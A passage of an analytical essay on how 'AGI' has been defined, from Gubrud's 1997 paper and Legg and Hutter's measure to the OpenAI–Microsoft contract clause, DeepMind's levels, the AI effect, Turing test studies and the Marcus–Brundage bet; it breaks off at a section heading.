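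Defenders of general intelligence can point out that people who score above average on one kind of mental test tend to score above average on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a single measure called the general factor, or *g*.

The general factor may not carry over to machines, because it describes how abilities vary together among people. A language model can be strong in one ability and very weak in another. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. An employer who can infer something about a person's other abilities from an IQ score may therefore be able to infer much less about a model's. The general factor also doesn't measure breadth. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no differences for a general factor to summarise, but people would be just as versatile as they are now.

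### Vague words in science and law

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. LeCun would reject that wording, but they compare models with people throughout, so their argument holds almost unchanged if "human-level" replaces "general".

A vague word can be useful in science. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they study life anyway, because dogs clearly are alive and rocks clearly aren't. Similarly, a pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence, and most people would say that an ordinary adult has it. So AGI isn't meaningless merely because its boundary is blurred. But Astra may fall in the blurred region, as viruses do for life. If so, someone could know all the relevant facts about Astra and still be free to call it AGI or not.

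People also defend the term because contracts and policies already use it. That use gives it practical consequences, but the parties to a contract can define a word however they like, and Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by a sum of money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific is most useful here, because a law would be easier to enforce if it named a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help.

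### Does this help the sceptics?

Some critics say that AGI means nothing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote one who calls it "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". If that were right, Brockman's "I think we're there" would be meaningless, and so would "AGI is far away", Wendy Hall's doubts about 2030 and Hassabis's forecast. A sceptic could still complain, as Gary Marcus did in September, that Brockman and Huang had announced something they hadn't defined, but she could not also say that Astra lacks what AGI requires.

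The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that AGI has several meanings and that people often don't say which one they intend. "AGI is here" can then be true by an undemanding definition and false by Hassabis's, and "AGI is far away" also needs a definition. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart say in an earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence*, that these definitions also rest on incompatible values. If they are right, more test results won't lead people to agree on which definition to use.

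LeCun is a sceptic, but he does not think the idea is empty. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". A month after he and Hassabis quarrelled over that word, both said at Davos that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

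LeCun's claim that human intelligence is specialised doesn't support that judgement, which depends on evidence such as the tests with physically impossible videos. It may even help his opponents, because if people are also very good at some things and very bad at others, uneven ability alone can't disqualify a machine from human-level intelligence. The sceptics would then have to say which weaknesses matter and why.

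Hanna and Bender's doubts also don't depend on the term "AGI". They object to the suggestion that a program which predicts words could fill gaps in social services or do science on its own. Anyone can check that suggestion against what such programs do in a welfare office or a laboratory.

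## How definitions of AGI have changed, and in which direction

Early on, the best-known promoters of the term AGI used it for years without defining it. That history gives little support to the idea that AGI once had an agreed meaning, which accusations of moving the goalposts depend on.

### A paper on war and the title of a book

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how self-copying microscopic machines and advanced AI might set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the thinking in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a person. His examples included running a factory, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He did not require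 the systems to be conscious or to have skills the job didn't need.

In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he preferred this to "strong AI" partly because "strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak. In MIRI's 2013 interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he says the new name lacked "a certain pizazz". He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007.

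In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalled that he had meant the term as the name of a field of study. People online then began to ask when "AGI" would arrive, so the term came to mean a kind of machine and needed a definition. He thought that perhaps he should have given one at the start.

The revived term was vaguer than Gubrud's, but not clearly stricter or looser. It helped a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when most of the field worked on single tasks. Others resented it. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, because it implied that research on narrower problems was frivolous.

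### A formula without a pass mark

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offered a formal measure. They first defined intelligence in words, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned this into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent. An environment μ is any world, game or puzzle that a computer program could generate and that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across all possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, which have shorter programs. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits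 has a weight of about one in a million.

If there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 5, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that did perfectly in the simpler one and failed completely in the other would score 0.125, while an agent that earned half the reward in both would score about 0.078. The specialist scores higher because the weighted results are added together, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another, as in an ordinary average.

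Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness admitted that it was hard to turn the measure into a practical test. The measure's weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions but rejects this use of the principle.

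Legg and Hutter's measure does not refer to people and sets no level at which an agent counts as generally intelligent. This weakens one form of the charge against companies. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as part of an original standard that others later weakened, but the measure had no threshold to lower. Their stronger point is that Legg and Hutter cared about success across a huge range of environments, which a fixed set of benchmarks does not cover.

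### OpenAI's charter and the loss of physical work

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is looser than Gubrud's definition because it covers only most work, but stricter because the systems must outperform people and act with little supervision. It gave OpenAI a goal that investors and the public could understand, though OpenAI did not specify in the charter which jobs to count or which humans to compare the systems with.

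Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to economic definitions of AGI because they see them as departing from an earlier, cognitive idea. Gubrud's paper counts against that history, since he also defined AGI by the work it could do. Economic definitions are therefore not recent, though they may still be bad.

The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Earlier researchers often assumed it did. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The later "coffee test" required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that common definitions stopped including physical tasks when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever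 a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

This is the clearest case of the definition of AGI being loosened before the recent boom. The change helped software companies, because they could now meet it without building a robot.

Others have sometimes weakened OpenAI's definition of AGI when restating it. Fortune (2025) describes it as performing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". That version excludes physical work and lets a system qualify by matching people, whereas OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform them.

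### AGI as a term in a contract

The definition of AGI took on commercial importance in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and it gave OpenAI power over its largest backer.

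The wording of OpenAI's charter was a poor basis for a decision worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, made the year before, set a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors. Willison recounts that the figure, about $100 billion, came from documents OpenAI had given to investors. Because the reported wording required only the ability to make the profit, deciding whether OpenAI had met the test might have depended on a forecast.

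This threshold defined AGI by the money a system made instead of by its intelligence. A cheap, popular product could meet it without being very general, while price competition could keep a brilliant system from meeting it. The threshold set a much stricter condition for ending the contract, which protected Microsoft, but it was a different test of intelligence rather than a stricter one.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration, according to Fortune. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI was planning to use the release of an AI coding agent to make such a declaration. The public never learned how OpenAI's right to decide fitted with the profit threshold.

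On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement as part of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft held about 27%. The agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

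These terms made it harder to declare AGI but did not make the definition of AGI any stricter. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) did not name the panel's members or give a test for them to apply. Three weeks later, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a panel would decide.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. They replaced the arrangement on 27 April, so the panel never had to answer. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence stopped being exclusive.

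OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce AGI.

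The immediate reason for the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information. The change does not seem to have been caused by any disagreement about machine intelligence. OpenAI became free to use other cloud companies, while Microsoft secured an income that no announcement about AGI could stop.

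Microsoft took $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The sum combines revenue share and cloud services, and the split between them is unknown. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" during that quarter. Under the terms of October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended the revenue share. By September 2026 a declaration had no contractual effect, so OpenAI could not have used one to escape its obligations, and nobody outside the company had a duty to check it.

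### Levels and stages

While the lawyers needed a single threshold, researchers were moving towards scales. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*. Their scheme sorts systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which has six levels:

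- Level 0 is no AI.
- Level 1, "emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Level 2, "competent", reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "expert", reaches at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "virtuoso", reaches at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "superhuman", outperforms everyone.

The chess computer Deep Blue counted as a virtuoso but narrow AI. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini counted as "emerging AGI" because they did about as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

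The scheme is therefore looser than the charter at its lowest level and far stricter at its highest. It allowed chatbot makers, including Google, to call existing products AGI, while it reserved the higher levels for systems that nobody had built. Morris and her colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must manage to count as general, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison. Morris told Scientific American that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research". Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, calls the levels a first step and lists abilities that make the required breadth more definite.

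Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown staff its own five-stage scale: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that act for a user, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. An organisation can do things that no individual can, so the last stage requires more than a typical person's abilities. But the stages mostly describe what AI does for its users, and don't specify how reliably or in how many fields. The scale let OpenAI announce progress without having to announce AGI. That year, Sam Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

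### Typical people or Einstein

In the podcast of December 2025, Legg separated two standards that people often conflate. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have proved capable of, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI, but Legg said he had never found a definition of it without serious problems.

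Legg proposed a two-phase test of minimal AGI. Examiners would first give the system thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and it would have to match that performance on every one. Then a team, which could look inside the system, would spend a month or more searching for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The system would fail if the team found such a task. This second phase resembles Toby Walsh's challenge about eight-year-olds.

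Minimal AGI is a hard test to pass because a single failure disqualifies a system. If 95% of adults could pass each task, and results on different tasks were independent, the chance that a given adult would pass 100 tasks would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher, but many ordinary adults would still fail. In this respect minimal AGI is stricter than the 2007 measure, which lets a system make up for failures on some tasks with success on others. Legg defends the rule by arguing that a system isn't general enough if it fails at something almost anyone can do. In his view, the systems of late 2025 failed on continual learning and some visual reasoning, such as working out which of two cars in a picture is actually bigger.

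Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" for something close to Legg's full AGI. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer told him that Altman wished everyone would agree that we had "whooshed by AGI" and were moving towards superintelligence. "I'm sure he does wish that," Hassabis replied, and said AGI should not become a marketing term. Marcus (2026) quotes the rest of the reply in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis defined AGI as having *all* human cognitive capabilities, a definition he later repeated to Wendy Hall, and named Einstein, Picasso and Mozart as his models of creativity. He then added "physical intelligence", with elite athletes as his example.

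This is the strictest of these definitions of AGI, and no single human would meet it. It also restores the physical requirement that others had dropped. Hassabis said there had "always been a scientific definition", but neither Gubrud nor Goertzel required a machine to equal Einstein, and Legg says he originally gave no definition. A high standard suits Google when a competitor claims to have reached AGI first, though it also delays any such claim by Google.

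Brockman went to the other extreme in September, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This is looser than the charter's definition because it sets no breadth, level of skill or test. It gained OpenAI publicity without requiring the company to show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. By the end of November, Brockman and Altman were asking AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent *superintelligence* should become, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

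### Which accusation fits the history?

The table sets out the main definitions, together with that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Date | Author | Required breadth | Required skill | Physical work | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | Nearly any industrial or military job that needs human thought | Rivals or surpasses the human brain | Only the thinking behind it | Job by job |
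| About 2002 | Legg and Goertzel | Broad, with no list | Human level and beyond | Not stated | No |
| 2007 | Legg and Hutter | Every computable environment | A score with no pass mark | Not treated separately | Only by approximation |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated | Yes, once someone lists the jobs |
| 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft (reported) | None | Able to earn about $100 billion | Not stated | Roughly |
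| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | Wide range of tasks | From unskilled adult to better than everyone | No | Yes, once someone chooses the tasks |
| 2024 | OpenAI's five stages | From conversation to running an organisation | Rises with each stage | Not stated | Loosely |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Legg, minimal AGI | Whatever people can typically do | Typical adult | No | Yes, in two phases |
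| 2025 | Legg, full AGI | Everything human minds can do | Best ever | No | With difficulty |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | All human abilities | Best ever | Yes | With difficulty |
| September 2026 | Brockman | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |

Most earlier definitions of AGI set the threshold somewhere around ordinary human ability. Since 2023, definitions have spread towards both extremes rather than moving steadily in one direction.

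Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse AI's promoters of weakening the term as commercial incentives grew. Their account fits the gap between OpenAI's 2018 charter and its president's remarks in September 2026, but not the charter itself, which OpenAI wrote before it had a product that anyone could have called AGI. The account only partly fits the disappearance of physical work from definitions of AGI. Mitchell attributes that change to the difficulty of robotics, though it benefited companies whether or not they intended it.

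The opposite accusation is that critics have raised the bar until AGI means superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now use the term mean either superintelligence or something else, such as having a soul or being conscious. Some texts do equate AGI with superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, defines AGI as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human abilities in all relevant domains, but it was written about the danger of such machines, not to belittle current ones. Legg also recalls that, from the early days, some people connected AGI with a transformation of society. They expected AGI to be decades away, so they defined it by its effects, such as economic growth. The drift towards superintelligence therefore came partly from people who feared AI or had great hopes for it.

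At least one prominent critic has raised his standard. In October 2025 Gary Marcus signed the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark. In 2026 he wrote that he shared Hassabis's definition, which requires the highest human creativity. A system could meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second. The paper had more than thirty authors, so his signature may reflect a compromise. He endorsed Hassabis's definition some months before Astra appeared, so he was not reacting to its results.

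OpenAI's case is more serious because its charter defines AGI, and its president announced the AGI era without applying that definition. Willison found that the definition had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI could still apply it to Astra by publishing a list of occupations and comparing the model's work with that of people in those jobs.

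## When changing the test is fair

People can change the feats they judge machines by, such as winning at chess or passing for human in conversation, as well as their definition of AGI. Many complaints about moving goalposts concern critics who lose interest in a feat once a machine has managed it.

### The AI effect

Computer scientists call this tendency the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. *The AI effect today* (2025) quotes her as saying that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. According to Packt's *Always one step ahead*, Tesler's own wording was "Intelligence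 is whatever machines haven't done yet".

Hofstadter's wording is about what gets called AI, while Tesler's is about intelligence itself. A* search, a pathfinding method used in many games, was new AI in the 1960s and is now called an ordinary algorithm, but that change of name doesn't weaken anyone's argument. Tesler's wording, taken as a definition, would mean that no machine could ever be intelligent, because any task a machine succeeded at would no longer count as requiring intelligence.

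Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the "stochastic parrot" objection. They say critics predict that language models will fail at new problems and, when the models succeed, predict failure at slightly harder ones. In their view, a hypothesis that critics narrow each time the models succeed is dogma.

This is a fair complaint about a person who keeps changing the standard, but McCorduck's chorus includes many people. If one philosopher said in 1970 that chess requires intelligence, and another says today that writing a good novel does, neither has changed their standard. Even if AI's critics are dogmatic, that doesn't make any machine intelligent. *The AI effect today* argues that such denials reflect an aversion to the idea that intelligence is a material, computational process. That might explain why some people reject a result, but they could still be right to reject it.

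A friend of the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard suggested, in Scientific American, imagining how today's AI would have looked in 1995. He thought most people then would have called it humanlike. They would have had no earlier position to defend, but they would also have had no experience of how language models go wrong, and first impressions can mislead, as they did with ELIZA's users.

### How much a pass is worth

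Sceptics answer the charge of moving the goalposts by saying that a test only stands in for an ability. A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour to judge how they will drive for years. If learners start passing by memorising the examiner's route, changing the route is sensible and fair. Similarly, if a machine passes a test by a method that doesn't need intelligence, the test was a poor measure of intelligence.

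Bayes' rule shows when this answer works. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are generally intelligent and 900 are narrow. (All the numbers in this example and its variations are invented.) A system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general. Suppose 90% of general systems pass a test and 10% of narrow ones do. Then 90 general systems and 90 narrow ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being general.

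If 60% of narrow systems can pass, perhaps because the questions resemble their training data, 540 narrow systems pass along with the 90 general ones. A pass then raises the chance that a system is general to only 90 in 630, or about 14%.

Two people can therefore agree about the result and the arithmetic and still disagree about how often narrow systems pass. A sceptic whose estimate rose from 10% before the result to 60% afterwards needs independent evidence for the change. An engineer might find the test questions in the training data, for example, or a system that everyone agrees is narrow might pass too. The sceptic can't cite this system's pass as evidence that narrow systems can pass, because whether this system is narrow is the point in dispute.

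A pass can by itself justify some suspicion of the test, if the sceptic already had doubts about it. Suppose she thought a narrow system's chance of passing was equally likely to be 10% or 60%. By Bayes' rule, the pass raises her confidence in the 60% figure from 50% to 78%. But it also raises the chance that the system is general, from 10% to 22%. A pass is always some evidence of generality as long as general systems pass more often than narrow ones.

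Small amounts of evidence also add up. Passing five tests of the weaker kind, which 60% of narrow systems pass, would raise the chance from 10% to about 46% if the results were independent. A critic who explains away each result separately, and goes back to 10% every time, is ignoring evidence, and this is the best argument for Chen and colleagues' word "dogma". But the results may well not be independent. If training on huge numbers of similar questions explains all five passes, the last four add very little to the first.

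Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by choosing the test after seeing the results. A narrow system with a 10% chance of passing any one test has an 88% chance of passing at least one of twenty independent tests, so reporting only that pass gives almost no evidence of generality. When OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Gary Marcus, asked how many it had tried, as Marcus reports in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. Solving ten out of ten problems picked at random would be astonishing, but solving ten out of 11,000 would also show the model's limits.

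### Chess

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains a prediction about chess as well as Tesler's remark. Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, so he thought a narrow system had almost no chance of passing this test. He imagined that the program might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to discuss poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a match in 1997. It chose its moves by searching roughly 200 million positions a second. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

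The change was fair, even though it looks like a clear example of the AI effect. IBM's engineers knew how Deep Blue chose its moves, and it could do nothing except play chess, so people had plenty of evidence that it was narrow, and not just a wish to think so. Even people who believe AGI has arrived don't date it to 1997. Hofstadter also admitted that he had been wrong about chess.

A critic can't simply reuse this argument against language models, because nobody fully understands how they reach their answers, and they can do many things besides pass any one test. A critic who says that a language model passed by a shortcut therefore has to identify the shortcut.

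Hofstadter responded differently to language models. In a 2023 interview, he said their progress had shaken some of his most basic beliefs and that he feared AI would soon leave people far behind. He had dismissed an earlier result for a good reason, but later results changed his mind, which shows that the AI effect is a tendency with exceptions.

Other critics hold a view that no feat by a machine could change. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. It treats each amazing feat as proof of human progress, but denies that any computer thinks. Its author isn't moving the goalposts, because he never proposed a test that a machine could pass. But if he wouldn't accept any success as evidence that a machine thinks, he can't use its failures as evidence that it doesn't.

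### What Turing proposed

To pass the Turing test, a machine has to talk about whatever its questioner likes, so a pass is harder to dismiss than a win at chess. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing offered the test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he didn't want to settle by surveying how people use those words. Kenny Easwaran points out at Daily Nous that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the paper after the title.

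*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the original game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. The man pretends to be a woman to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, with a human as the other contestant. The machine passes if interrogators are wrong as often as they were when the man played.

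Turing also predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure was not part of his criterion. But in 2014 enthusiasts at the University of Reading made the test easier by relying on the figure to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

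Turing also expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*), but people who say in 2026 that machines think can still expect to be contradicted.

Some people made the test stricter long before a machine passed. Hugh Loebner founded an annual chatbot competition in 1991, with a $100,000 prize for passing a two-player version of the test. The organisers later reserved that money for a "Total Turing Test", which requires a robot body. According to Temtsin and colleagues, they did this partly because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any real capacity for thought. That was a good reason to change the test, though requiring a body doesn't stop a machine from using conversational tricks.

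### Language models and the Turing test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, first released in 2025) provides the best evidence that machines can now pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research service. In each game, an interrogator had two typed conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the AI system half the time.

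Some of the language models were told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others were given only some background information and told to convince the interrogator that they were human. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% |
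| LLaMa-3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without the character | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 played a character, the interrogators judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

Temtsin and colleagues had found the opposite with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They let interrogators take as long as they liked, and all but one of the 37 identified it correctly. The time limit might explain the difference, but so might the model or the character it played, a student who wrote in formal language. Jones and Bergen later tripled the time to 15 minutes. In 396 games with new participants, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. So more time doesn't seem to help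 interrogators much, at least up to 15 minutes, though several hours might.

Jones and Bergen can also be faulted for not running the man-and-woman game, without which they couldn't apply Turing's criterion exactly, but this makes little difference. If interrogators identified the woman correctly 60% of the time, a machine would pass by Turing's rule as long as they were right no more than 60% of the time against it. Jones and Bergen set the limit at 50%, which is stricter unless people are worse than chance at telling men from women.

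The instructions are a more serious problem. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when told to play a character and 36% when it wasn't. The model and its knowledge were the same, so advice about how to behave roughly doubled its win rate. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. They are right that this takes considerable skill at conversation, but they concede that the models couldn't work out for themselves how to appear human.

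The interrogators' questions also limit what the test can show about intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a contestant was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA, rather than the person, to be the human because ELIZA seemed too rude or sarcastic to be AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence was the hardest part of seeming human in 1950.

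*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from Finland, where judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. However, 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges had modest skill.

These findings give critics good reason to think that a system can pass the Turing test without general intelligence. The evidence comes from what the interrogators did and from the effect of the instructions, so it doesn't depend on assuming that GPT-4.5 is narrow. But critics who used to cite clumsy conversation as proof that chatbots lacked intelligence should now give language models credit for conversing well.

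### Marcus's bets

A sceptic can guard against the charge of moving the goalposts by saying in advance what would change his mind. Marcus has done this more than once. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicised a bet that Marcus had offered Musk on what AI would be able to do by 2029, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk never replied to the offer, which covered five tasks, including working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

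On 30 December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, in the opinion of judges they both accept:

1. Follow a new film, including the plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it without inventing anything.
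2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
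8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, while Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins, so Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the odds to be fair to him. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance on the page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. But they also thought it 96% likely that AI would manage more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030.

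In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. The judges don't have to rule until after 2027. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI on the films, novels, obituaries, legal briefs or long programs under the bet's terms, so success at these tasks is undemonstrated, but AI hasn't been shown to fail at them either.

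Marcus and Brundage also don't say how rare an error must be. To be 95% sure that a system invents cases in fewer than 1% of its briefs, the judges would have to check about 300 briefs and find no invented cases.

The closest evidence on video games is Astra's performance in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, but those are small games made for a test, while the bet covers almost any new game. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made an easier prediction, that by the end of the year AI would probably play Pokémon, or something equally difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old.

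Astra's ten mathematical results are the closest AI has come to a prizewinning discovery. Marcus says they contain no new theory or technique, and Davis ranks them far below the problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. No AI-written book or screenplay seems to have come close to a prizewinning standard.

Davis also thinks AI is not close to converting arbitrary proofs. His example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has been formalising for two years. The bet no longer requires anything so hard, because Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task after an objection from another mathematician, Daniel Litt. A system now has to convert proofs from 20 papers without a failure, and those proofs must rely on material already in formal libraries, or close to it. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports that Astra's results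 came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. That is relevant progress, though people still have to check that each formal statement means what OpenAI claims.

### Do the bets demand superintelligence?

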